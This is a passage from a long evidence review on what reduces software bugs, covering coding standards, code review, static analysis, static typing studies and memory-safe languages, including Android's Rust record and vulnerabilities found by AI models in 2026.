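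Defenders of MISRA C have mostly offered arguments rather than measurements. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 22/WG 23's *Annotations to N0099 made during Meeting 6*, from an international standards group, notes Hatton's analysis but calls MISRA C "a good basis for actionable language guidance". On MISRA's own forum, one member wrote that a restricted subset of C helps only as part of a good process. Mackenzie, a programmer who had asked for evidence, replied that the process and the engineers probably deserved the credit, and that other guidelines, or none, might work as well. MISRA has since published a 2012 edition, and none of these measurements apply to it.

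### What reviewers catch and miss

The most impressive figure for code review comes from IBM in the 1970s, where Michael Fagan introduced formal inspection meetings that participants prepared for. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) reports that inspectors found 38 defects per 1,000 lines, while unit tests found 8. Inspection accounted for 82% of all the defects found, which excludes any that nobody found.

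Reviewers today usually read changes on their own screens, without a meeting. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports that only about 15% of reviewers' comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect, and at least half concerned maintainability. But Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* objects that this doesn't measure the share of defects that reviewers catch. If 15 out of 100 comments identify bugs, the code may have contained 15 bugs or 150. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents should replace human reviewers, interprets the Microsoft paper as showing that reviews fail to catch deep logic errors. The Microsoft paper can't establish this because it doesn't count the errors that reviewers missed.

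In the Microsoft data, developers found only 33% of a reviewer's comments on their changes useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, but about 67% by the reviewer's third review of it. Comments were less useful on changes involving 20 or more files. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* summarises earlier experiments in which reviewers' expertise predicted the number of defects found better than anything else, and changing the review procedure made almost no difference.

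Reviewers can easily miss an error when the edited line looks correct on its own. Google requires a review of every change, but it still found 31 copies of one such bug. In Java, a common formula combines the two halves of a 64-bit number by shifting it 32 places. If somebody later changes the variable to a 32-bit number, the program still compiles, but the shift does nothing, so the number cancels itself out and the result is always zero. A simple tool can detect every instance by comparing the size of the shift with the type. Boogerd and Moonen cite a comparison by Wagner and colleagues in which reviewers found every type of defect that bug-finding tools found, as well as others, but the tools were more thorough on the types they covered.

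Giving reviewers an AI-written review to start from did not solve this problem in an experiment reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024). Each of 29 developers reviewed three small programs with planted issues: one without help, one starting from a review by GPT-4, and one starting from a review that listed every planted issue. With GPT-4's review, developers found more of the minor issues than they did unaided, but no more of the serious ones. They mostly looked at the parts of the code that the review pointed to. Even the complete review saved them no time, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Today's models write better reviews than GPT-4 did, but a person who has to confirm every comment will still need that time.

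AI also gives reviewers more code to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined whether programmers at a company with a mandate to double output had to fix bugs more often after merging AI-written changes. They opened a bug fix within a week 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes, but they also opened feature changes 4.8 points more often. They seem to have been busier in general, so the extra bug fixes are not a clear sign that weaker review let more bugs through. The evidence is weak either way, because the data did not show whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change.

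### The moment a warning arrives

Facebook's static analyser Infer checks code for errors such as data races and uses of missing values. According to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, the Infer team first ran it every night on the company's whole Android codebase and assigned 20 to 30 of the reported issues to the developers best placed to fix them. The developers fixed almost none of them. The fix rate rose to over 70% when the team set Infer to comment on each change during code review, even though the analysis and its rate of false alarms stayed the same.

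The developers gave two explanations. A nightly report interrupts their work and forces them to recall how other code works, whereas during review they already have the code in mind. A nightly report may also go to someone who has never worked on the code.

The bugs themselves may explain part of the difference. The nightly run covered code already in use, while the review comments covered only problems that the new change introduced. Errors that survive testing and use tend to matter less. When Google surveyed its developers, they considered 74% of the issues caught at compile time to be real problems, but only 21% of those found in code already checked in. If the same ratio held at Facebook, developers would still have fixed about 20% of the nightly reports, or four to six of them. This calculation is rough because it mixes two companies, but it suggests that timing had its own effect.

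Showing warnings during code review was not enough to make static analysis succeed at Google. The company tried three times to make FindBugs, a static analyser for Java, part of its programmers' routine. In 2006 it put the results of a nightly run on a dashboard, which few programmers visited. In 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week on the warnings. They reviewed 3,954, filed bug reports for 44% of them and fixed 16%. Google then posted the warnings during code review, as Facebook later did with Infer. False alarms made programmers lose confidence in the tool. Each programmer could also customise the results, so colleagues saw different warnings on the same code. Google stopped posting the warnings in 2011.

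Google's later system, Tricorder, limits false alarms. Its team counts any warning that a programmer does not act on as a false alarm, even if the warning is correct, because a warning that nobody understands does no good. A check's warnings may appear in code review only if fewer than 10% of them are false alarms, and the team switches off checks that do worse until their developers improve them. By Hatton's different definition, about 97% of MISRA C warnings would be false alarms. In January 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" on Tricorder's warnings more than 5,000 times a day, and users clicked "Not useful" about 250 times.

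Google turns its most reliable checks into compiler errors, because its developers ignored compiler warnings. Before switching on an error, a team uses a tool to generate fixes for every existing violation, and the owners of each project review them. This keeps old mistakes from stopping anyone's work. The checks must never reject correct code, and they must not concern style. Checks for many serious problems don't meet those conditions, so Google reports these problems during review and lets the programmer decide what to do.

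### How much discipline achieves

One advantage of conventions is that a team can adopt one by writing a sentence, and can make an exception without changing any software. For example, Holzmann's rules require programmers to check the result of every function that returns one, but checking whether a message printed successfully has little point if the program would carry on regardless. In such cases, Holzmann lets programmers use their judgement and mark the result as deliberately ignored. Conventions can also cover questions that no simple checker can answer, such as whether a name is misleading or a design will be hard to change. Oakwood Computing's *MISRA C Enforcement in the Safer C Toolset* cites a 1995 estimate by Hatton that tools can enforce only 30–40% of an average standard.

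Besides finding faults, review has benefits that compiler errors don't provide. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, another study at Microsoft, found that reviews spread knowledge through a team and led to alternative solutions.

IBM's inspections are the best evidence of how well discipline works by itself, since people found those defects by reading. JPL's record is harder to attribute to discipline alone. NASA wrote that its Mars Science Laboratory mission, which landed the Curiosity rover in 2012, would rely on more software than all earlier Mars missions combined. JPL's coding standard for such software draws on both MISRA C and Holzmann's ten rules. But Holzmann chose rules that tools could check and required daily analysis, so any success under them is partly due to enforcement. Holzmann reported "encouraging results" from the rules' early use at JPL, but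 did not compare those results with a project that used the same tools and tests under a different standard.

The NXP projects come closer to such a comparison, because their developers followed no coding standard. In the phone television project, the number of open fault reports rose to almost 40 while the team was adding features, then fell to zero by the end, when the team concentrated on fixing faults. MISRA violations increased over the same period, mainly because the team added one very large file. In the second project, the developers tested the software heavily before shipping it, and Boogerd and Moonen expected few faults to remain. Both teams cleared their known faults by testing and fixing, without a coding standard.

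## Do static types reduce bugs in ordinary application code?

Programmers write much application software in Python, JavaScript and Ruby, which are dynamically typed, meaning they check types only while the program runs. A type error shows up as a crash or a wrong result, and teams rely on testing to find it. A static type system would report many of these errors before the program runs. Whether that leaves fewer bugs in the finished program depends on how common type errors are and how many testing would have caught anyway.

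### Experiments with programmers

In 1998, Prechelt and Tichy published an experiment that came close to comparing a convention with its enforced version. Their 34 participants, mostly doctoral students in computer science, each wrote two small C programs. They wrote one in ANSI C, whose compiler checks that the values passed to a function have the types the function expects, and the other in K&R C, an older version without this check. As Hanenberg, Kleinschmager and colleagues (2013) point out in *An empirical study on the impact of static typing on software maintainability*, participants had documentation and written types in both cases, and the difference was whether the compiler checked the types.

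In Prechelt and Tichy's experiment, the finished ANSI C programs contained significantly fewer errors in function calls, and participants using ANSI C finished their second program faster. Dan Luu's *Literature review on the benefits of static types* (2014) is sceptical of both results. Completion time did not differ significantly on the first program or on the two combined, and only some of the many defect comparisons were significant. The defect result is still believable, since a check on function calls ought to reduce errors in them. But the programs were tiny (one inverted a 2×2 matrix), so the experiment can't show how much such errors matter in large programs.

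Hanenberg (2010) worried that participants' familiarity with existing languages would distort a comparison, so he invented a language, Purity, in two versions that differed only in their type systems. According to Treude's (2012) review of *An Experiment About Static and Dynamic Type Systems*, Hanenberg split 49 students into two halves, taught each half one version, and gave them 27 hours to write a scanner, which splits text into symbols, and a parser, which works out how the symbols fit together. The students with dynamic types finished a basic scanner significantly faster. The two groups' parsers did not differ significantly on 400 tests. Inventing a language avoided the distortion from familiarity, but it introduced another because every participant was a beginner in Purity.

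Later experiments used Java, which has static types, and Groovy, a related language that programmers can use as Java without the types. Hanenberg and colleagues had 33 people, 30 of the original 36 being students, complete nine short tasks in both languages. The programs were a small game and an email client with the same structure under different names. The clock ran until the code passed all its tests. The mean times, added up by kind of task, were:

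| Kind of task | Java | Groovy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using undocumented classes (5 tasks) | 61 min | 80 min |
| Fixing type errors (2 tasks) | 6 min | 30 min |
| Fixing semantic errors (2 tasks) | 27 min | 21 min |

Hanenberg and colleagues concluded that static types helped with four of the five tasks on undocumented classes and with both type errors, but not with semantic errors, which are logic errors such as a missing call.

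Each participant did every task twice, once in each language. Because people are usually faster the second time, half started with Java and half with Groovy. Those who started with Groovy were faster in Java on all nine tasks, which practice alone could explain. Those who started with Java were still faster in Java on three tasks, despite having less practice when they used it. On another three they were about equally fast in both, which suggests that the benefit of types roughly cancelled the benefit of practice. On the remaining three, including both semantic errors, they were faster in Groovy. Both groups were therefore faster in whichever language they used second on these three tasks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of types from that of practice there.

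The result for type errors is the clearest, but the design of the tasks nearly guaranteed it. The Java compiler reported the mistake, while Groovy users saw a failing test and had to trace the cause. The two type-error tasks account for 23 of the 36 minutes that participants saved overall by using Java, so a different mix of tasks would have produced a very different total. Because the researchers had planted the errors, the experiment measured how quickly people repair a type error, not how many they would have left in their own programs.

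The experimental conditions may partly explain the result for undocumented classes. The researchers removed hints about types from variable names, and participants had no documentation and only a simple editor. Groovy programmers would normally have more informative names. But documentation doesn't seem to replace types. In a later experiment by Endrikat and colleagues, which Luu summarises, types helped more when participants also had documentation. Luu cautions that the researchers chose a task on which they expected types and documentation to matter, and that the participants' university taught in Java.

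An earlier experiment in the same series, with 20 participants, tested the effect of writing type names in code without checking them. Participants worked faster with an unfamiliar library when its code included type names, but a single wrong name made them slower than having no names. This suggests that type names are useful as a convention, and that enforcement is valuable partly because it keeps the names correct.

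A few experiments favour dynamic languages by a wide margin, but they are poorly controlled. In 2000, Prechelt compared 80 programs that solved the same problem in seven languages. Programs in dynamically typed scripting languages took at most half as long to write as those in C, C++ or Java. However, the scripting programmers were volunteers who timed themselves, and some had read the problem days before they started. In a 90-minute hardware design contest, five of the nine people using Verilog produced a working circuit, while none of the five using VHDL, which has stricter types, finished in time. Two of the VHDL users blamed type problems. Because the task was so short, the contest mostly measured the initial effort of satisfying a type checker.

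### Adding types to real bugs

Gao and colleagues studied 400 known JavaScript bugs rather than people. For each bug, they used the report and fix to decide which types to add to the buggy code, and typed only the part that the fix had changed. If Flow or TypeScript reported an error there, they counted the bug as detectable.

In this test, Gao and colleagues added only types that would also fit the corrected program. Otherwise, they could "detect" any bug by declaring the sum of two numbers to be a boolean, which would produce an error even in a correct program. They first spent at most ten minutes on each bug, then took as long as necessary on the 18 still undecided. To check their judgement, all three researchers independently assessed 80 of the bugs and agreed completely on 86% of them.

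Flow and TypeScript each detected 60 of the 400 bugs, or 15%, and both detected 57 of the same bugs. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure for projects like these is probably between 11.5% and 18.5%. The type annotations needed to expose a bug averaged about two words or symbols and took four or five minutes to add. A team starting from scratch would have to annotate far more code, because it wouldn't know where the bugs were.

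Researchers disagree about whether 15% is a lot. An engineering manager at Microsoft told Gao and colleagues that a change preventing 10% of such bugs would be "a no-brainer", unless it did something like double development time. *Do Developers Read Type Information?* (2026) cites the same result as a sign that neither checker was particularly effective. The manager's test seems better, because a tool that catches a small share of bugs is worthwhile if it takes little effort to use. But the experiment didn't measure the effort of keeping a whole program typed.

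The 15% figure also understates how many errors type checkers catch, because the sample is biased towards bugs that reached shared code. Suppose programmers make 400 type errors and 600 logic errors. Type errors often crash a program as soon as the faulty line runs, so suppose running and testing the code finds 90% of them but only 60% of the logic errors. That leaves 40 type errors and 240 logic errors in the shared code. A researcher who samples those 280 bugs will find that a type checker could have caught 14% of them, even though it would have caught 40% of the original 1,000 mistakes.

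In this example, users would never have encountered the other 360 type errors, so the checker's main benefit for those errors is that programmers find them sooner. The understatement therefore matters a great deal for programmers' time but much less for the number of bugs in the finished product.

Hindsight, however, inflates the 15% figure. Gao and colleagues knew from one fix that a variable could be `null`, so they added a type that allowed for it. The original programmer may not have known this, and could have written a type that hid the problem. The 15% also depends on a team typing all its code and fixing every error the checker reports, which programmers often don't do. In the TypeScript projects that Ray, Posnett and colleagues studied in *A Large-Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in Github* (2017), about half of the variables had the type `any`.

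Estimates of the share of Python bugs that static types would catch vary widely. *Toward a Corpus Study of the Dynamic Gradual Type* (2025) describes a small experiment in which three type checkers together detected 14 of 40 bugs (35%) from ten projects without anyone adding types. Robert Smallshire classified about 2.7% of Python bugs on GitHub as type errors, but gave few details of his method. Luu also describes a study by Evan Farrer, who translated four Python programs into Haskell, a language with strong static types, and found 17 bugs in about 7,600 lines. If those programs had 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines, a rough industry figure, the translation exposed between 4% and 15% of them.

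### The GitHub dispute

Another approach is to compare projects in different languages. In 2014, Ray and colleagues published the first version of their study, which covered 729 popular projects on GitHub, in 17 languages. They treated a commit (a saved set of changes) as a bug fix if its description contained a word such as "bug", "fix" or "error". They then estimated how the number of bug fixes depended on the language, using a statistical model of this form:

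log(expected bug fixes) = a + b₁ log(commits) + b₂ log(age) + b₃ log(size) + b₄ log(developers) + c(language)

The last term, c, is estimated for each language and shows whether projects in that language have more or fewer bug fixes than average after allowing for the other factors. Because the model uses logarithms, this term multiplies the expected number of bug fixes by e^c. In the 2017 version, c was 0.18 for C++ and −0.26 for Haskell. If a project in an average language had four bug fixes, a similar one in C++ would have 4 × e^0.18 ≈ 4.8, and one in Haskell would have 4 × e^−0.26 ≈ 3.1.

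The 2014 paper reported that 11 of the 17 languages differed significantly from the average. Among functional languages, the statically typed ones had somewhat fewer bug fixes than the dynamically typed ones. Ray and colleagues warned that the effects were small, with language accounting for less than 1% of the variation that the model explained. They also suggested that the kind of person who likes strict functional languages might explain the difference. But they wrote in their conclusion that the data suggested "static typing is better than dynamic", and many readers took the finding as proof that static typing prevents bugs.

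Some of the data on TypeScript, which had appeared to be the safest language, were wrong. Luu noted in a review that its three leading projects included Bitcoin and Litecoin, which are C++ programs. TypeScript files end in `.ts`, but so do some files that hold translations of a program's menus and messages. Ray and colleagues corrected the error, and TypeScript's apparent advantage disappeared in the 2017 version of their paper.

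In *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality* (2019), Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues repeated the main analysis with the original data and method, and reproduced 10 of the 11 associations. They then checked the data and found 18 projects related to Bitcoin, many of them sharing the same history, so the original study had counted some bugs several times. They also found that most of the "JavaScript" commits in V8, Google's JavaScript engine, were tests for errors in C++ code that was missing from the data.

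The keyword search caused more trouble. It counted one commit as a bug fix because the description mentioned "infix operators", which contains "fix". Berger and colleagues asked ten professional developers to judge 400 commits, with three people looking at each. The team estimated that 36% of the supposed bug fixes were something else, and that the search had missed 11% of the real ones among the other commits. The errors also varied between projects, and the search did especially badly on one whose programmers wrote that they had "closed" issues rather than "fixed" them.

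After correcting what they could, Berger and colleagues found that four associations remained. C++ had more bug fixes than average, while Clojure, Haskell and Ruby had fewer. This pattern supports neither side of the argument about types, because C++ and Haskell have static types while Clojure and Ruby have dynamic ones. The differences were also too small to be of much use. The model's predicted ranges for bug fixes in future projects overlapped substantially even for C++ and Clojure, the two extremes.

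Ray, Devanbu and Filkov (2019) disputed this account of their study in *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019*. They argued that the reanalysis mostly confirmed their work, since seven of the nine associations in their 2017 version remained significant under a milder statistical correction. They also examined 12 of the commits that Berger's developers had rejected and judged ten to be real bug fixes. Berger, Maj and colleagues (2019) replied in *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²*, where they defended their corrections and argued that nobody can settle the question by collecting data from GitHub.

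Part of this disagreement is about the threshold for statistical significance. A study that tests many languages can find differences by chance. With 16 independent tests and the usual 5% threshold, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56%, if no language has any effect. Both groups accepted that some correction was reasonable, but Berger and colleagues also used a threshold of 1%. Under the milder correction, the results for C and Objective-C are significant at 5% but not at 1%. These choices don't change the size of the effects, which both groups describe as small.

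Furia, Torkar and Feldt (2021), in *Applying Bayesian Analysis Guidelines to Empirical Software Engineering Data*, reanalysed the original data using Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each effect instead of classifying it as significant or not. They wanted to demonstrate the method, not to settle the dispute. They concluded that these data give no simple answer about which languages are most prone to faults. A team could still use such a model to study a narrower question about projects like its own, but the answer would depend on the same imperfect labels.

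A comparison of JavaScript with TypeScript avoids some of these problems, because the two languages differ mainly in their types. *A Systematic Comparison of the Software Quality of JavaScript and TypeScript Applications on GitHub* (Bogner and Merkel, 2022) examined 604 applications, about half in each language. The TypeScript code had fewer patterns that suggest poor design and scored as easier to understand on a standard measure. But bug fixes made up 20.6% of commits in the TypeScript projects, compared with 12.6% in the JavaScript ones. The TypeScript projects also took 33 days to resolve a bug, compared with 32 for the JavaScript projects.

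These results don't show that TypeScript causes bugs. A team that reports and labels its bugs carefully will have more recorded fixes than a careless team with the same number of bugs, and careful teams may be more likely to choose TypeScript. Bogner and Merkel suggest looking at the complexity of the projects and the experience of the developers. Among the TypeScript projects, those that used `any` less had cleaner code and resolved bugs faster, although the correlations were weak. Their share of bug fixes was no lower.

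### Why the measured effects are modest

The programs in the experiments were small enough for one person to remember what every part did. Luu points out that even a three-month project, which many companies would consider small, is orders of magnitude larger than anything in the controlled studies. The real projects in Gao's sample were also small, with a median size of 1,736 lines. Types should matter more when a programmer has to use code that somebody else wrote years ago. The Java and Groovy experiment offers slight evidence for this, since Java saved about seven minutes on the task with twelve unfamiliar classes and less than five on the task with two.

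Programmers also differ so much that an experiment can easily miss a useful effect. On the task with twelve classes, the slowest person using Java took five times as long as the fastest, while the average person took only 1.6 times as long in Groovy as in Java. In the same experiment, the standard deviation of total times in Java was about half the mean. If times varied by a similar amount in Hanenberg's 2010 experiment, two groups of about 25 students would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was around 40% or more. A type system that saved 15% of a team's time would be valuable, but such an experiment would usually show no significant difference.

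Testing removes some of the errors a type checker would catch, and programmers also compensate for the lack of static types in other ways. In a 2009 pilot study of a type checker for Ruby, the four participants thought about types as they worked and put hints about them in function names. The checker's warnings rarely gave them new information. This is weak evidence because the study was so small and the programs were short. Farrer did find type errors in Python programs that already had tests, but those tests may not have been thorough, so the result doesn't show what a checker adds to good testing.

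Some programmers may expect more protection from static types than they get. *From Logic to Toolchains* (2026), a study of bugs in TypeScript projects, cites research showing that developers are often surprised that TypeScript removes types before the program runs. Such developers might leave out the run-time checks that external data needs.

Comparisons between existing projects can also mislead because teams choose their own languages. A comparison will exaggerate the benefit of static types if careful programmers prefer them, and hide it if teams choose them for their largest and hardest projects. Controlling for project size and age removes only part of this bias, since nobody has a good measure of how careful a team is or how hard its problem is. Assigning languages at random would remove the bias, but few companies could afford to build the same large product several times. Researchers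 can run such experiments more cheaply with AI agents, though the results may not apply to people.

Finally, a count of all bugs can hide a large effect on a few kinds of bug. Berger and colleagues looked closely at two projects and found that only 5% of the bugs were related to the language. A language that prevented all of those would reduce the total by 5%, which is hard to detect when a third of the labels may be wrong. Ray and colleagues found that language mattered more for memory errors than for any other cause of bugs. These errors made up about 5% of the fixes and were most common in languages such as C and C++. Berger and colleagues could not repeat this part of the analysis because the categories in the data did not match the published counts. The finding is still plausible, since programmers have far fewer chances to make memory errors in a language that manages memory automatically.

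## Do memory-safe languages and safe libraries reduce security vulnerabilities?

Memory errors made up only about 5% of the bug fixes that Ray and colleagues counted on GitHub, but they cause a large share of the worst security vulnerabilities. An attacker who takes over a program through a memory error can use everything the program has access to, whereas a missing permission check usually exposes one kind of data. Google reported that in 2022, memory-safety flaws were 36% of the vulnerabilities in Android's security bulletins, but 86% of those with the highest severity rating and 89% of those that an attacker could exploit remotely.

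### Android's record

Android contains tens of millions of lines of C and C++. Around 2019, its team began to prioritise three memory-safe languages, Java, Kotlin and Rust, for new code and left most of the old code alone. Java and Kotlin manage memory automatically. Rust relies on ownership rules instead, which makes it suitable for low-level work that Android's programmers would otherwise do in C++.

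Google has published the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities and their share of the total for three years. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of all vulnerabilities | Other vulnerabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | about 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% | about 150 |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% | about 115 |

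*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory-safety vulnerabilities fell below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. The usual share in the industry is about 70%.

The memory-safety share exaggerates the improvement, because other kinds of vulnerability became more common. If those had stayed at about 70 a year, the share in 2022 would have been 55% instead of 36%. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities isn't affected by this, and it fell by 84% between 2019 and 2024. The number for 2026 may be hard to compare with those for earlier years, because Android's November update alone fixed more than 200 vulnerabilities of all kinds (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*), whereas the bulletins of 2022 listed about 20 a month.

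Vander Stoep also compared how often programmers rolled back Rust and C++ changes, or withdrew them because of problems. Among medium and large changes, they rolled back Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes. Rust changes also needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review.

### Why changing only the new code works

It seems odd that Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell so fast when most of its code was still in unsafe languages. The explanation is that people keep finding and fixing the flaws in old code. Suppose that every remaining vulnerability is equally likely to come to light in any given month. The share that survives for t years is then

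e^(−t/λ),

where λ is the average lifetime of a vulnerability.

For example, suppose a team's C++ code gains 100 new memory-safety vulnerabilities a year and λ is 2.5 years. The code settles at 250 undiscovered vulnerabilities, of which people find and fix 100 a year. If the team then writes all its new code in Rust and adds no more of these vulnerabilities, discoveries fall to 67 a year after one year, 45 after two and 14 after five, even if the team rewrites none of the existing C++.

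Real teams switch to memory-safe languages gradually. Google (2024) simulated a codebase that doubles in size every six years and takes ten years to move its new code to memory-safe languages, with vulnerabilities having the same average lifetime of 2.5 years. The number of vulnerabilities dropped sharply even though the amount of unsafe code was still growing, because a smaller share of that code was recent.

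By the same formula, five-year-old code should have e^(5/λ) times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code, or 7.4 times fewer if λ is 2.5 years. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) estimated the lifetimes of 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source C and C++ projects. The average lifetime was about four years, with project averages ranging from about two years in Chromium, the code behind the Chrome browser, to about seven in the encryption library OpenSSL. Lifetimes roughly followed the exponential curve that the formula assumes. If λ is four years, five-year-old code would have about 3.5 times fewer vulnerabilities per line.

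The main argument against rewriting old code first is that the oldest code has the fewest flaws. Google (2021) found that about half of Android's memory bugs were less than a year old. It also judged that rewriting tens of millions of lines was "simply not feasible", but starting with the oldest code would be a poor choice even for a team with enough programmers.

### One near-miss in five million lines

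In 2025, Google found a memory-safety vulnerability (CVE-2025-48530) in Android's Rust code and fixed it before it reached a public release. It would have been the first such vulnerability to ship in that code. CrabbyAVIF, a library that decodes images, contained `unsafe` code that could write past the end of a block of memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the flaw had a severity score of 8.1 out of 10 and could have let an attacker run code remotely.

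Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, so one vulnerability gives a density of 0.2 per million lines. Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has historically had roughly 1,000 vulnerabilities per million lines, and describes the reduction as "more than 1000x". That description is conservative, since the ratio of the two densities is about 5,000.

It needs a margin, because a count of one is very uncertain. If vulnerabilities turn up independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution with some expected value μ. The 95% interval for μ runs from the value at which a count of one or more would have a 2.5% chance to the value at which a count of one or less would have a 2.5% chance:

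1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025, so μ ≈ 0.025

e^(−μ)(1 + μ) = 0.025, so μ ≈ 5.57

Dividing both limits by 5 million lines gives a density between about 0.005 and 1.1 vulnerabilities per million lines. Rust's density would then be between 900 and 200,000 times lower than that of C and C++. The figure of 1,000 is therefore reasonable to quote, since it is close to the smallest reduction that the count allows. If the C and C++ figure includes only vulnerabilities that reached users, the matching count for Rust is zero, and the upper limit on Rust's density falls to about 0.7 per million lines.

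About 4% of Android's Rust code, or 200,000 lines, is inside `unsafe` blocks. If those lines were as prone to memory errors as C or C++, they would contain around 200 vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep doesn't know why they have far fewer, but suggests that programmers examine `unsafe` blocks more closely and that Rust still applies most of its checks inside them.

### Could something else explain the difference?

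The Poisson interval allows for chance but not for differences between the two bodies of code, such as age. Android's Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. If programmers added the 5 million lines evenly over five years, and vulnerabilities have an average lifetime of 2.5 to 4 years, people would have found only 43% to 57% of them by now. Correcting for this raises the upper limit from 1.1 per million lines to between 2.0 and 2.6, which is still 400 to 500 times lower than 1,000.

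The choice of components probably matters more. Google wrote in an earlier post that "many" of its C and C++ components had more than one vulnerability per 1,000 lines, and gave as examples media, Bluetooth and NFC, the short-range radio used for payments. These components process data from strangers, so they attract both attackers and researchers. The average for all of Android's C and C++ must be lower. At the 2019 rate of 223 a year, ten years would produce 2,230 vulnerabilities, or about 110 per million lines in a codebase of 20 million lines. This estimate is crude because Android has more lines than that, which would lower the density, and the bulletins leave out less severe flaws, which would raise it.

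With both corrections, Rust's density would still be about 40 times lower than that of C and C++ (110 ÷ 2.6), even at the upper limit. Less thorough searching could explain the remaining gap only if researchers had missed dozens of vulnerabilities in the Rust code for each one they found. They may well have searched it less, because it is less likely to contain memory errors. But Android uses Rust in security-sensitive code, including the system that stores encryption keys, a component that looks up internet addresses over the network, and the image decoder that had the near-miss.

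Better tools could also explain part of the fall in Android's vulnerabilities. In the same years, Google added a safer memory allocator and several error detectors to Android phones, and tested old code more thoroughly. Google argues that other projects adopted these tools without a comparable change in their mix of vulnerabilities. The comparison is useful, although nobody matched the projects for size or exposure. Better detectors also tend to raise the number of reported vulnerabilities at first, because they expose old ones.

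Differences in skill seem unlikely to explain much. Vander Stoep's comparison of rollbacks and reviews covers only changes by Android's own programmers, many of whom write both Rust and C++. It also compares changes of similar size. Rust fits slightly more functionality into each line, which should make a Rust change more likely to be rolled back than a C++ change of the same length.

But the comparison doesn't account for the age of the surrounding code. C++ programmers are more likely to be modifying an old component that nobody fully understands, where any change is risky, and this may explain some of the fourfold difference in rollbacks. The gain in review time is smaller and even harder to attribute. Vander Stoep suspects that much of the improvement between 2023 and 2024 came from the team's growing experience with Rust.

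*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) graded the evidence for 15 ways of protecting software against AI systems that find vulnerabilities. Only memory-safe languages had "strong" evidence. That grade depends on Android figures that Google collected about its own product. Under the grading criteria, several years of consistent results counted as confirmation, even if no second organisation had repeated them.

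### The flaws that AI models found in 2026

Models that search code for vulnerabilities are a new source of evidence. Anthropic uses its Claude models, including Claude Mythos Preview, to search open-source software. By 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects, according to its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026). The dashboard lists 95 public CVE records, of which 65 (68%) are labelled as memory errors. Of those 65, 50 involve reading or writing outside a block of memory, and 15 involve using memory after freeing it.

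Memory errors make up much less than two thirds of vulnerabilities overall. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that they accounted for 17.3% of all vulnerabilities published in the CVE catalogue between January 2024 and September 2026. The share was 36.3% at the large American companies that had early access to Mythos Preview. These companies make much of the world's system software.

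Mosk explains that AI searches favour memory errors because a model can test for one by running the program with a suitable input and checking whether it crashes or sets off an automatic memory checker. A missing permission check has no such test, because someone has to know who was supposed to have permission. Anthropic's researchers wrote that they focused on memory corruption for this reason. They also searched many C libraries, where memory errors are common. The models can find other flaws too. After Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 150, the browser's developers wrote, as quoted in LWN's *Firefox*, that they had seen no category of flaw that people could find and the model could not.

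At least two of the 65 memory errors were in Rust code. One was in Suricata, which monitors networks for attacks, and the other was in Firecracker, Amazon's program for running virtual machines. Android's near-miss was therefore not unique, but calculating the density of memory errors in Rust code would require knowing how much of it the models searched.

The AI searches also test the idea that old code becomes safe. The average lifetimes include only vulnerabilities that people eventually found, so they leave out any that were too obscure to find. Long before AI, researchers disagreed about whether code becomes safer with age. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the rate of vulnerability discovery in the operating system OpenBSD fell over seven and a half years, and another in which the rate for the web servers Apache and IIS hardly changed.

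If lifetimes follow the exponential curve, 2% of vulnerabilities should survive for ten years if the average lifetime is 2.5 years, and 8% if it is 4 years. Lbath and colleagues found that the monthly number of reports of severe bugs at least ten years old was 6 to 11 times as high in July to October 2026 as in 2025. Much of this increase reflects a rise in reports of every kind. But old bugs' share of those with a known age also rose by 6 to 9 percentage points, which is a lot when the curve predicts a total share of only a few per cent. The evidence is patchy, because outside the Linux kernel researchers know the age of only 2–3% of the bugs.

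Old code thus seems to have contained more flaws than its discovery rate suggested. In *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, Gaynor, an Anthropic employee, warns against assuming that the future rate of discovery will resemble the past rate. This weakens the claim that old C++ is safe to leave alone, but not the case for writing new code in a memory-safe language. A team that keeps writing C++ will still have its old flaws and will add new ones for AI models to find.

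Finding old flaws faster helps defenders only if somebody fixes them. Maintainers had fixed 629 (12%) of the 5,087 vulnerabilities that Anthropic reported. In *The Day After the Zero-Days*, Provos (2026) argues that faster patching can't keep up and that programmers should instead use structural rules that make whole classes of bugs irrelevant. Provos added one such bug to OpenBSD's networking code in 1998.

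### Making existing C++ safer

Teams can make C++ safer without changing languages. Much C++ code stores lists in containers from the standard library, and by default these don't check positions:

```cpp
std::vector<int> prices = {20, 35, 50};
int price = prices[5];   // there is no sixth item
```

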